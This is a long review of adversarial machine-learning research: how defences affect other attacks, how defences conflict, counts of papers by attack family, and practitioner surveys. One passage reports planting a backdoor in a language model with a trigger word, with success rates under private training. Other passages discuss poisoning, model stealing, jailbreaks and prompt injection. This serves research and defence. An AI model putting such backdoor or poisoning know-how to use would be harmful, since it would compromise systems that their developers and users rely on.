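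Wen, Backes and Zhang's membership attack used each image's distance from the decision boundary. At a false-positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, it flagged 10.2 times as many of the 10,000 most important images as of the 10,000 least important. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio was 27.9. They conclude that more important records are more vulnerable, and treat importance as a stand-in for memorisation.

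The choice of attack could have produced this result. Important images tended to have a low loss and to lie far from the boundary, so they are mostly typical images that the model classifies easily. An attack with one threshold for all images is most likely to flag these images. It also tends to miss the most heavily memorised ones, as Li and colleagues found for the loss attack. None of the study's four membership attacks was LiRA, which would be a better test.

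Important images also made model stealing more effective. With 1,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 model, an attacker obtained a copy with 53.8% accuracy using the most important images and 33.3% using the least important. This is close to what the definition of importance implies, since a record that is useful for training the original should also be useful for training a copy. The advantage disappeared when the attacker queried the same model with images of faces or images from TinyImageNet.

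Poisoning important images made backdoors more effective, especially when the attacker could poison only a few. Importance made no clear difference to attribute inference or data reconstruction. It mattered in both membership inference and model stealing, but this doesn't show that the two attacks exploit a common weakness, since membership inference reveals information about the important record, while in model stealing the attacker already has that record and uses it to copy the model.

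### One defence, several risks

The *Amulet* library covers evasion, privacy attacks and model stealing. Its developers used it to measure how well an attacker could copy adversarially trained models. They varied the bound on changes to the input and used census records, LFW (a collection of face photographs) and two image datasets already described. The table shows the agreement between copy and target. The figures for undefended models come from separate runs in another experiment.

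| Dataset | Undefended | Bound 0.01 | Bound 0.03 | Bound 0.05 | Bound 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The developers conclude that adversarial training may make models easier to steal, because agreement between the copies and their targets often rose as the perturbation bound increased. But agreement was lower than for undefended models in 11 of the 16 cases, which mostly suggests the opposite. The comparison is cleanest on CIFAR-10, where the undefended models in the two experiments had nearly the same accuracy. At a bound of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the copies agreed with their targets 79.2% of the time, seven percentage points less than for undefended models.

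The 99.7% on LFW probably doesn't show that the theft succeeded. At that bound, the target's clean accuracy had fallen from 82.9% to 66.0%, and its average robust accuracy was only about six points lower. A model that gives nearly every face the same label would produce such figures, because attacks would rarely change its answer and a copy would have almost nothing to learn.

Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference. On the census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two points for both race and sex. On LFW it rose by up to six points for race, within the variation between runs, and fell slightly for sex.

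The library's developers also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, which they adapted to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in some of the 67,349 training sentences, with the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger. They measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer, with and without differentially private training.

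| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

A privacy defence stopped a poisoning attack when the attacker controlled about one sentence in a thousand, but did not help when the attacker controlled one in twenty. With 67 poisoned sentences, clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.1% at an epsilon of 1 and to 94.2% at an epsilon of 8.

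The developers relate this pattern to the formal guarantee, which also weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. But the guarantee is far too weak to explain the measured protection. Even at an epsilon of 1, it would allow 67 records to multiply the chance of a bad outcome by $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$. The protection probably comes from clipping and noise, which keep a small group of unusual records from having much effect. An attack designed to get around clipping and noise might do better.

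### Overfitting and memorisation as a common cause

The results so far form no simple pattern. Duddu and colleagues looked for one in their 2023 survey of how defences affect other risks. They conjecture that a defence makes other attacks easier or harder because it changes how much a model overfits or memorises, or relies on the model doing so.

Neither cause is easy to manipulate directly, so their framework uses eight factors that influence them:

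- the size of the training set
- the length of the "tail", meaning how many classes have only a few records
- the number of input attributes, such as the columns of a census table
- how far the model prefers stable attributes, which go on predicting the label when the data change, to spurious ones
- how smoothly the loss curves
- how distinguishable the model's outputs are, for instance between members and non-members or between groups of people
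- the distance of training records from the decision boundary
- the model's capacity, or number of parameters

For each defence, Duddu and colleagues used earlier papers to decide whether its effectiveness rises or falls with each factor. They did the same for the success of each attack. Their rule for predicting a side effect has four steps:

1. List the factors that the defence and the attack have in common.
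2. For each factor, compare the directions. If both rise or both fall with the factor, it predicts that the defence makes the attack easier. If they differ, it predicts that the defence makes the attack harder.
3. If all the factors agree, accept their prediction. If not, use expert knowledge to decide which factor is dominant, and follow that one.
4. Test by experiment whether the other factors also matter.

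Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. In the table, a plus sign means that the defence or attack works better with more of the factor, or that the defence increases the factor. A minus sign means the reverse.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | + | − | Less |
| Length of the tail | − | + | Less |
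| Preference for stable attributes | + | − | Less |
| Distance from the boundary | + | − | Less |
| Difference between outputs on members and non-members | + | + | More |
| Capacity | + | + | More |

Four of the six factors predict less leakage, but experiments have repeatedly found more. The rule gives the right answer only if an expert decides that the difference between members and non-members outweighs the other factors. Duddu and colleagues support this choice by arguing that the smoothness of the loss, the distinguishability of outputs and the distance from the boundary are dominant, because attacks exploit them directly and defences change them, whereas a defence does not usually change the size of the training set.

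The two dominant factors, distance and distinguishability, still lead to conflicting predictions. Duddu and colleagues add that most inference attacks rely on distinguishability, while evasion and poisoning rely on the other two factors. With that judgement included, the prediction is correct.

The sign for distance is also questionable. It is based on the observation that records far from the decision boundary tend to be less memorised and so less exposed. But label-only attacks guess "member" when a record is far from the boundary. These attacks depend on how much members and non-members differ in distance, which the average distance of the training records doesn't measure.

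### How much the rule predicts

Duddu and colleagues report that the rule's predictions agree with most of the published findings in their survey. This is not an independent test, because the signs and the findings often come from the same papers. For example, the plus sign for adversarial training and distinguishability comes from the study by Song and colleagues that found the increase in membership leakage. Saying that adversarial training makes members more distinguishable is also almost the same as saying that it makes membership inference easier.

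The same is true of the effect of private training on evasion. The common factors are the length of the tail, which predicts more robustness, and the smoothness of the loss and the distance from the boundary, which both predict less. If the last two dominate, the rule correctly predicts that private models are easier to fool. But the directions of those two effects come from the experiments on private training that had already found these models easier to fool.

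Model stealing shares only one factor with adversarial training, capacity, and a prediction based on capacity is the opposite of what Khaled and colleagues reported. Duddu and colleagues list this pair among 11 that their rule does not cover, mostly because the defence and the attack share too few factors. They also say that an exact algorithm would be difficult to create, that their framework shows correlation, not causation, and that there may be other causes.

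They tested the rule on two combinations they considered unexplored, which they chose because they already had the necessary programs. The rule predicted that training a model to treat groups of people equally would make its inputs harder to reconstruct. On census records with 10 attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes, this training made no significant difference, as they had expected.

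They also predicted that publishing explanations of a model's answers would reveal general facts about its training data. Using three kinds of explanation, an attacker could usually tell whether the training set was half women or had some other proportion, and was right up to 81% of the time when the model used 15 attributes. Because they compared the attack with guessing and not with an attack on the answers alone, the experiment shows that explanations leak such facts, but not that they reveal more than an attacker could already learn. Neither test involved evasion, membership inference or model stealing.

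Other results offer a more independent check. The survey lists the effect of private training on model stealing as unexplored, although *ML-Doctor* had already measured it. The only factor the two have in common is again capacity, which implies that private training should make stealing easier. *ML-Doctor* found this on CelebA but not on the other three datasets. The two factors that adversarial training and attribute inference have in common imply that adversarial training should reduce leakage, but Duddu and colleagues left the answer open because they thought another factor, whose effect could go either way, would dominate. *Amulet* later found no consistent effect.

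Some evidence also conflicts with the causes the framework proposes. The framework associates overfitting with better reconstruction, but Liu, Wen and colleagues found that inversion usually worked better on less overfitted models. In July 2026, Torp and colleagues reported that inversion failed against a model that had memorised nearly all its training photographs with shuffled labels. Overfitting and memorisation remain good explanations for much of membership inference, which exploits these properties, but the evidence that they also explain reconstruction and model stealing is much weaker. For now, the framework is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting results.

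### Defences that interfere with each other

Because no defence covers every attack, developers need to combine defences, and one may undo another. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) examines differential privacy and protection against evasion when each is combined with tools for proving ownership of a model or dataset. One such tool is watermarking, in which the owner adds odd records with chosen labels to the training data and later checks whether a suspect model has learned those labels.

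Duddu and colleagues report that watermarking conflicts with both differential privacy and adversarial training. Watermarking requires the model to memorise a few unusual records, which differential privacy is meant to prevent. The experiment on the language model suggests the size of the watermark matters. If a watermark behaves like a backdoor, private training would almost erase one made of 67 records, but one made of 3,367 would survive.

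Fingerprinting with adversarial examples conflicts more directly with adversarial training, because making the original model robust also makes the fingerprint harder to create. According to *Amulet*, earlier work showed that fingerprints based on the decision boundary fail when the model is adversarially trained. An owner may therefore have to choose between preventing evasion and being able to prove theft.

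Many other pairs were still unexplored in 2022. The overview in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* has a question mark for the pair of evasion and model inversion, although Mejia and colleagues had compared ordinary and robust models in 2019. It also has question marks for membership inference combined with watermarking, fingerprinting, explanations and fairness.

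Testing every combination would take a lot of work, so Duddu and colleagues later developed a method called Def\Con to predict which defences conflict. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary by their research group, describes how it works. The developer notes whether each defence acts before, during or after training, and checks whether a later defence removes a weakness that an earlier one relies on. For example, a watermark added to the training data before training relies on the model's weakness to poisoning, so a later defence that reduces this weakness would conflict with it.

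A combination counts as effective if each defence works about as well as it would alone. Def\Con correctly predicted the results for seven of eight combinations that others had already studied and for 27 of 30 new ones that Aalto SSG then tested. The group also reports the first effective combination of three defences.

Def\Con addresses a narrower question than the framework based on overfitting and memorisation, which may be why it predicts better. Using it requires knowing only what each defence does and relies on, which developers usually know from the design. It does not predict whether compatible defences make some other attack easier, so developers still have to test that by running the attacks on the combined model. *Amulet* cannot yet do this for two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy.

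## Counts of the research literature

Many findings about adversarial examples do not carry over to the other attacks, so researchers probably understand a family of attacks less well if it has few papers of its own. Evasion has the most papers in the few counts that separate the families, but its lead ranges from quite small to very large depending on how one sorts the papers.

### Counts by attack family

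Papers that say evasion dominates seldom give a number. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) calls it the most common attack and "thus the most-studied". *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also calls it the most common. The most common attack is not necessarily the most studied, since researchers can study an attack heavily even if few criminals use it. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, write that most academic work has focused on evasion, but they don't give a count.

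Most of the existing figures come from four security conferences: IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. From 2019 to 2021 they published 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning systems, excluding those on federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. If each paper is assigned to one main family of attack, about half are on evasion, about 20% each on poisoning and membership inference, and about 10% on model stealing. Evasion's share fell over the three years and poisoning's rose.

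Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give a more recent count from the same conferences in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They were studying how companies handle reports of AI vulnerabilities, and used academic papers for comparison. They started with 359 papers from 2020 to 2024 and excluded those about usability and those that use AI to detect attacks or find software flaws. Of the remaining 260, a quarter were about model extraction and inversion, and more than 64% fell into two other categories, "adversarial attacks" and "instruction tuning".

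The 64% probably includes some poisoning papers, so it can't be used as a figure for evasion. If no paper is counted twice, the two results leave at most 11% for everything else, including poisoning. But the public list that Piao and colleagues started from has 46 papers up to 2024 under poisoning and backdoors, which would be about 18% of 260.

That list, gnipping's *Awesome-ML-Security-and-Privacy-Papers*, is on the code-sharing site GitHub and now runs to 2025. Counting the entries under its main headings gives these totals:

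| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attack and defence | 110 |
| Backdoors | 40 |
| Other data poisoning | 14 |
| Distributed learning, mostly poisoning and backdoors | 22 |
| Membership inference | 21 |
| Data recovery | 18 |
| Other work on the privacy of training data | 56 |
| Model extraction | 10 |
| Security of language models | 45 |

Under these headings, evasion has 110 papers, five times as many as membership inference and eleven times as many as model extraction. Its lead is much smaller over training-data privacy as a whole, where three headings total 95 papers. Those headings include leaks from federated learning and work on unlearning, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model.

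The list also has errors. The heading for adversarial attacks includes one title twice, as well as several papers about malware detectors going out of date that don't involve adversarial examples. A fake-audio detector appears under three headings, including data recovery. At least one defence against model extraction is listed under watermarking instead. The list is accurate enough to show that evasion has the most papers, but not to measure its lead precisely.

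Four conferences also do not represent the whole field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China, which it gives as 27% of the world total. That implies about 33,000 articles, so the 359 papers that Piao and colleagues began with are roughly 1% of the literature. Output more than doubled in China and fell by 9% in the United States. ETO breaks its figures down by country and organisation, but not by type of attack.

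*A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning* (Paracha and Arshad, 2024) also has main findings on growth, authors, countries and keywords. Its data cover 2000 to 2023 and come from Scopus, a large publication database. Deep learning and computer vision were the most common areas for adversarial attacks.

Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* describes a count of papers by the AI security company Adversa from around 2021. Adversa put 65% of the papers under vision, 18% under data analysis, 13% under language and 4% under autonomous systems. The count suggests which areas to look at, but it is poor evidence that evasion dominates the research, because the categories are types of data rather than types of attack, and an image classifier can also leak its training data. The totals are also odd, with nearly 2,000 papers over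 a decade but more than 1,500 in 2019 alone.

No one appears to have published a recent count of papers by attack family that covers machine-learning conferences as well as security ones. Much of the work on adversarial training appeared at machine-learning conferences, so evasion might well have a larger share in a count that included them.

### Attack papers and defence papers

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Youqian Zhang, 2026), a more detailed study, compares the number of papers that attack AI systems with the number that defend them. The attack papers can cover any family of attack, so a finding that they outnumber defence papers is not evidence that evasion papers outnumber membership inference papers.

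Zhang began with 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are reviews that organise the research on a fairly mature topic. One is Duddu and colleagues' survey of how defences affect other risks. Zhang labelled each work in the 16 bibliographies by its main contribution. Attack papers find, demonstrate or improve an attack, and defence papers prevent, detect or certify against one. The analysis excludes surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24.

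Zhang argues that the imbalance is not due to a few outliers, because 11 of the 16 reviews (12 by the figures in the appendix) cite more attack papers than defence papers. Most reviews do cite more attack papers, but the size of the overall ratio depends heavily on two reviews. One, about black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other, about certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The table shows the effect of leaving both out, using totals that include duplicates.

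| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Zhang classes tools for avoiding facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone who uses one to protect their privacy might call it a defence. Swapping the attack and defence figures for the review of these tools would lower the overall ratio from 1.40 to 1.26.

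The imbalance was larger in papers from security venues than in those from AI venues:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

All four leading security conferences had more attack papers than defence papers, with attack-to-defence ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. Four large AI conferences had more defence papers, with ratios of 0.71 at AAAI, 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. But the computer-vision conferences had far more attack papers, with ratios of 4.64 at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV.

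Zhang takes this as a sign that each research community's norms influence what it publishes. That is plausible, but the choice of reviews may have produced part of the pattern. A review of black-box attacks cites many attacks on image classifiers, which often appear at vision conferences, and a review of certified robustness cites the mathematical work that machine-learning conferences publish. A sample drawn directly from each conference's proceedings would test Zhang's explanation better.

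Zhang then looked at further surveys, on topics from membership inference to deepfakes, giving their number as 21 in the text but listing 24 in the appendix. For the 15 with a usable ratio of attack papers to defence papers, the mean ratio was 2.15 and the range was 0.31 to 5.13. But a mean of ratios exaggerates an imbalance. If one survey had five attack papers for every defence paper and another had the reverse, the two would cancel out, but the mean of their ratios would be 2.6. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68. The calculation also omits a survey of unlearning that has 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it lowers the ratio of the totals to 1.45.

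So the reviews and surveys that Zhang chose probably cite more attacks than defences, but less than 2.15 times as many. The balance may be different in newer fields. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of robots and similar machines that run on large AI models, found 58 attack records and 61 defence records.

### Why defences may be fewer

Zhang explains this mainly by how much each kind of paper has to show. An attack only has to break one system under stated conditions, whereas a defence has to hold up across models, datasets and attackers who adapt to it, while keeping the model accurate and fast. A defence may also lose its value when someone breaks it, while the attack remains a discovery. Citing Duddu and colleagues, Zhang adds that researchers may have to measure a defence's side effects on other attacks.

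Some of the missing defences may exist outside the literature, because companies protect their models but have little reason to publish how. Other defences are engineering projects more than research papers. For example, researchers in a laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring the electrical signals of the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip.

Zhang also considers the objection that a young field should study attacks first, since nobody can design a good defence against a threat they don't understand. Some attack papers also show that a threat is weaker than people had thought. Zhang replies that adversarial examples, membership inference and model stealing are no longer young topics, and that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 when it should have narrowed. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because the trend comes from the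 same few reviews.

The figures also don't show what the ratio of attack papers to defence papers should be, and Zhang does not claim that it should be one to one. One good defence can counter many attacks. A large number of defence papers may mean little if most of the defences fail. All thirteen defences against adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues tested did fail. Fewer but better-tested defences could be more useful than having as many defence papers as attack papers.

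### A weak comparison between families

Zhang's appendix groups the further surveys by topic, so it seems to offer a comparison between attack families.

| Topic | Surveys | Attack papers cited per survey | Ratios of attacks to defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 25 to 94 | 0.60, 1.81, 3.57 |
| Membership inference | 4 | 17 to 64 | 0.31, 1.60, 1.83 |
| Model stealing | 2 | 18 and 76 | 2.11 |

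The surveys on adversarial examples cite more attack papers on average, but this is weak evidence of the size of each field. Four of the five are about one branch of the subject, physical attacks, such as stickers and patterned clothing that fool a camera. The surveys appeared in different years, and several may cite the same paper. The survey with the lowest ratio for membership inference is specifically about defences.

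The review of black-box attacks covers only part of the work on evasion but cites 172 attack papers, more than twice as many as the largest survey of either membership inference or model stealing. This is weak evidence that evasion has the largest literature, because the number of papers a review cites depends partly on how thorough it is.

### What distorts a count

Papers on model stealing are particularly hard to count with a keyword search because the attack has many names. Oliynyk and colleagues found that authors also call it extraction, reverse engineering, copying, duplication, mimicking and model approximation. Some call it an inference attack, a term that more often refers to attacks on training data. A search for "model stealing" alone would miss many of these papers. This is less of a problem for adversarial examples, because "adversarial example" is a fairly standard term.

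Search terms can also favour some families over others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) combined words for agents with words for security. The security terms included "jailbreak", "poisoning" and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that the model will read), but not "membership inference", "model stealing" or "privacy". The general term "attack" would still find many papers on those subjects, so the effect may be small, but the resulting collection is an unreliable guide to how much researchers care about privacy.

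Searching for "adversarial" has the opposite problem of returning too many papers. The word covers every attack family in "adversarial machine learning" but only evasion in "adversarial example". It also appears in the name of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and a second learns to distinguish them from real data. The two networks are adversaries only in training, and there need not be an attacker. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews 289 publications on the use of these networks in security, but its title would equally suit a review of defences against evasion. A count based on the word alone could include such papers as work on evasion.

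Counts based on citations are also out of date when they appear, because a review takes time to write and publish and so misses the newest papers. Zhang attributes the apparent decline in both attack and defence papers after 2022 to this delay. The problem is worse in fast-growing fields. In the review of embodied agents, 51 of the 58 attack records date from 2025 or the first seven and a half months of 2026.

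The hardest problem is how to classify attacks on language models. In gnipping's list, the heading for adversarial attacks and defences has 25 papers from 2023, 21 from 2024 and 13 from 2025. The heading for the security of language models has 1, 13 and 31 for the same years. The list may be incomplete for 2025, but that would not explain why the number of papers fell under one heading and rose under the other.

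This could mean that researchers are leaving evasion for other subjects, or that they are now studying it on language models. A jailbreak is an adversarial input, so it arguably belongs to evasion. Of the 31 papers on language models from 2025, 10 are under jailbreaking and 3 under prompt injection. If all 13 count as evasion, that family had 26 papers in 2025, about the same as in 2023. Some other language-model papers fit none of the families, such as those on detecting AI-written text or on models that invent software packages.

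Evasion's share of papers in older counts is a poor guide to current research. Most evasion papers from 2019 to 2021 were about classifiers, often image classifiers. Even if evasion made up half of all papers then and has a similar share today, the current papers could be mostly about jailbreaks, and results about small changes to pixels would not automatically apply to jailbreaks.

### Why evasion attracted so much work

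Some of the reasons are harmless, such as the earlier start of research on evasion. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the study of adversarial examples in neural networks to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which Zhang dates to 2014. According to Piao and colleagues, the first academic attack that stole a model came in 2016. The early researchers also left behind datasets, programs and trained models that others could use, and these probably mattered more than the two-year lead. The lead alone would not explain a large gap in later work, since there were few papers on any of these attacks at the time.

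Evasion experiments are also quick to run, since a researcher can download a trained classifier and attack it within minutes. Testing membership inference properly takes much more work. Li and colleagues, for example, trained 128 models for each training method to run LiRA. Altered images are also easy to show to readers. Adversa gave this as a reason researchers prefer image data, which it called "easier to attack and more convincing" as a demonstration.

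Evasion research also had a clear measure of success, robust accuracy, which lets researchers compare results from different laboratories. The standard measure for membership inference was misleading for years, and studies of model stealing still use so many different set-ups that few results are comparable. Adversarial examples also interest researchers outside security because they reveal how neural networks make decisions, so a count of security papers may include some that are mainly about that question.

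The same clear definition may not describe a real threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. A real attacker may have no reason to keep a change invisible, and may be free to use a completely different image. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* draws on tests of deployed systems and similarly finds that attackers have other methods. Companies' priorities also differ from those of researchers. Bieringer and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which practitioners worried most about theft and poisoning.

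Researchers can also publish many papers on a convenient problem without learning much. If one team publishes a defence, a second breaks it and a third repairs it, the count of evasion papers rises by three, although the only lasting result may be that the first defence did not work. Evasion's share of papers therefore probably overstates its share of what researchers have learned.

The harmless reasons seem enough to explain why evasion became the most studied attack. They explain less convincingly why so much work continued on the same narrow problem after Gilmer and colleagues criticised it in 2018. Convenience and the prospect of easy publication probably played a part, though counting papers cannot separate these motives from scientific interest.

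One test of whether a clear definition matters is whether work on membership inference increased after Carlini and colleagues proposed a better measure in late 2021. Under the membership inference heading, gnipping's list has 4 papers from 2021, 7 from 2022, none from 2023, 2 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. These numbers are too small and irregular to settle the question, and other papers on membership inference may be under different headings. A larger count that included machine-learning conferences could give a better answer.

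## What practitioners fear and what incidents show

Researchers have published more on evasion than on any other attack, but in surveys, people who build and run machine-learning systems tend to worry more about poisoning. The largest model attacks that companies disclosed in 2026 were cases of model stealing. Neither surveys nor disclosures measure harm directly, and each is biased in its own way.

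### Interviews and surveys

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and asked each to choose, from a list of eleven attacks, the one that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoors. Six chose model stealing, four model inversion and three membership inference. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs. (The published answers add up to 29, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

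Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting abuse within a day. One financial company said it feared an attack like the one on Tay. Physical attacks may have ranked low because the organisations did not make cars or drones. Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so many of the others may have chosen the attack they had heard most about.

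A larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found a similar order of threats. The survey described each attack in two sentences without naming it and asked how relevant it was to the respondent's work, on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". People could also reply that they did not know or did not understand. To check whether people were reading carefully, the survey included one made-up threat, altering training data to delete a model that did not yet exist.

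The table lists the attacks in the questionnaire's order. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between the ratings of an attack and of poisoning if people in fact rated the two alike.

| Attack | Mean rating, all 139 | 40 people with training in adversarial machine learning | The other 99 | p-value against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 | – |
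| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.05 |
| Backdoors | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 | below 0.01 |
| Made-up threat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 | below 0.01 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.42 | below 0.01 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 2.35 | 1.44 | below 0.01 |

Practitioners in the survey worried most about poisoning, though its lead over evasion is only borderline statistically significant. The differences among evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing could easily be due to chance, with p-values from 0.23 to 0.95. The survey therefore does not show that practitioners worry more about evasion than about model stealing or privacy attacks.

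Even poisoning's lead in the ratings is doubtful. Apart from the made-up threat, no attack was rated higher than the one before it, which one would expect if people lost interest as they went on. Because Grosse and colleagues could not randomise the order, they left this result out of their main findings. They add that poisoning may still be the most feared attack, since the earlier interviews also suggested it was.

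The averages also include people who gave no rating, evidently counted as negative numbers. The ratings of the made-up threat have a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 1.85, which is impossible on a four-point scale without values below zero. An attack that many people did not understand would therefore get a low average even if everyone who understood it was worried. This could explain part of the difference between people with and without training, which was largest for membership inference.

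Another weakness is that the statistical test treats the ratings of two attacks as if they came from different groups of people, although the same people rated both. A test that compared each person's ratings of the two attacks might have found differences that this one missed.

Grosse and colleagues had asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges before describing any attack. Respondents named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. They mentioned ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, 35 times. So the ratings compare threats that few respondents would have brought up themselves.

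Practitioners' reasons for worrying about an attack or dismissing it usually concerned their own systems. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given by 14 people, was that outsiders could not access the training data. Eleven dismissed evasion because outsiders could not access the inputs they would have to alter. Twenty-one considered membership inference relevant because it would result in a data breach, while others dismissed it because their data were not sensitive. Three dismissed model stealing because they replaced their models so often that an old copy would be worth little.

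The 15 respondents from IT security companies rated evasion, backdoors and membership inference significantly higher than everyone else did. Grosse and colleagues had expected healthcare workers to rate membership inference higher too, because medical records are sensitive, but found no significant difference. The sample included only 18 healthcare workers, so the test could have missed a real difference.

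The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five said poisoning best described what an attacker might do to one, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering the model. This agrees with the earlier order, but eight people are too few to show that opinion has stayed the same since 2020. The question was also about what attackers could do, rather than what practitioners fear.

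### Which systems outsiders can attack

Fear of an attack is reasonable only if someone could carry it out. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their projects and compared the answers with what each attack requires.

| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Share of systems |
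|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Evasion without the parameters | Inputs, and usually outputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoors | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with the parameters | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |

By this measure, poisoning drops from first place to near the bottom, and the three attacks that use queries rank almost equally because they need almost the same access. About a third of the systems let outsiders send queries and see the answers but gave them no other access, and a quarter gave them no access at all. A developer who opens a model to queries exposes it to all three attacks.

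The figure for poisoning is too low, because an attacker can also plant bad records in public sources before a developer collects them. Only 30.3% of respondents said none of their training data came from public sources. Nearly half adapted models that someone else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

Outsiders who can query a model may not be able to make enough queries to attack it. The next table compares the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published attacks needed, which Grosse and colleagues took from two reviews.

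| Queries | Systems with this limit | Papers on evasion | Papers on model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range of query limits that is rare in practice, because developers tend to allow either very few queries or any number. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with a higher limit or no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24% of the systems would allow that many queries. The attack that copied a robust CIFAR-10 classifier without any real images used 38.4 million queries, which at most 17% of the systems would allow.

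Evasion often needs fewer than 1,000 queries, so query limits hinder it less than they hinder model stealing. Limits also work only if an attacker cannot open more accounts. All these figures come from respondents, mostly in Europe and North America, describing their own systems, and they leave out any access the respondents did not know about.

### Evasion and poisoning in use

In the survey of 139 practitioners, 24 said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems. When Grosse and colleagues asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. Two of these were poisoning attacks. In one, employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

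The other three cases were evasion. In one, job seekers had stuffed their applications to do better in an automated search. In the other two, respondents reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, though both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Excluding those two cases leaves two of poisoning and one of evasion. No one reported membership inference or model stealing.

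Evasion in practice can be much simpler than the attacks researchers study. Another respondent had watched users learn what triggered a spam filter by trying out different comments, which requires no gradients, and then share what they found. Bieringer and colleagues, who interviewed 15 practitioners, mostly at European start-ups, likewise found evidence of partly automated fraud against machine-learning systems. A defence tuned to small changes in pixels would do little against either kind of attack.

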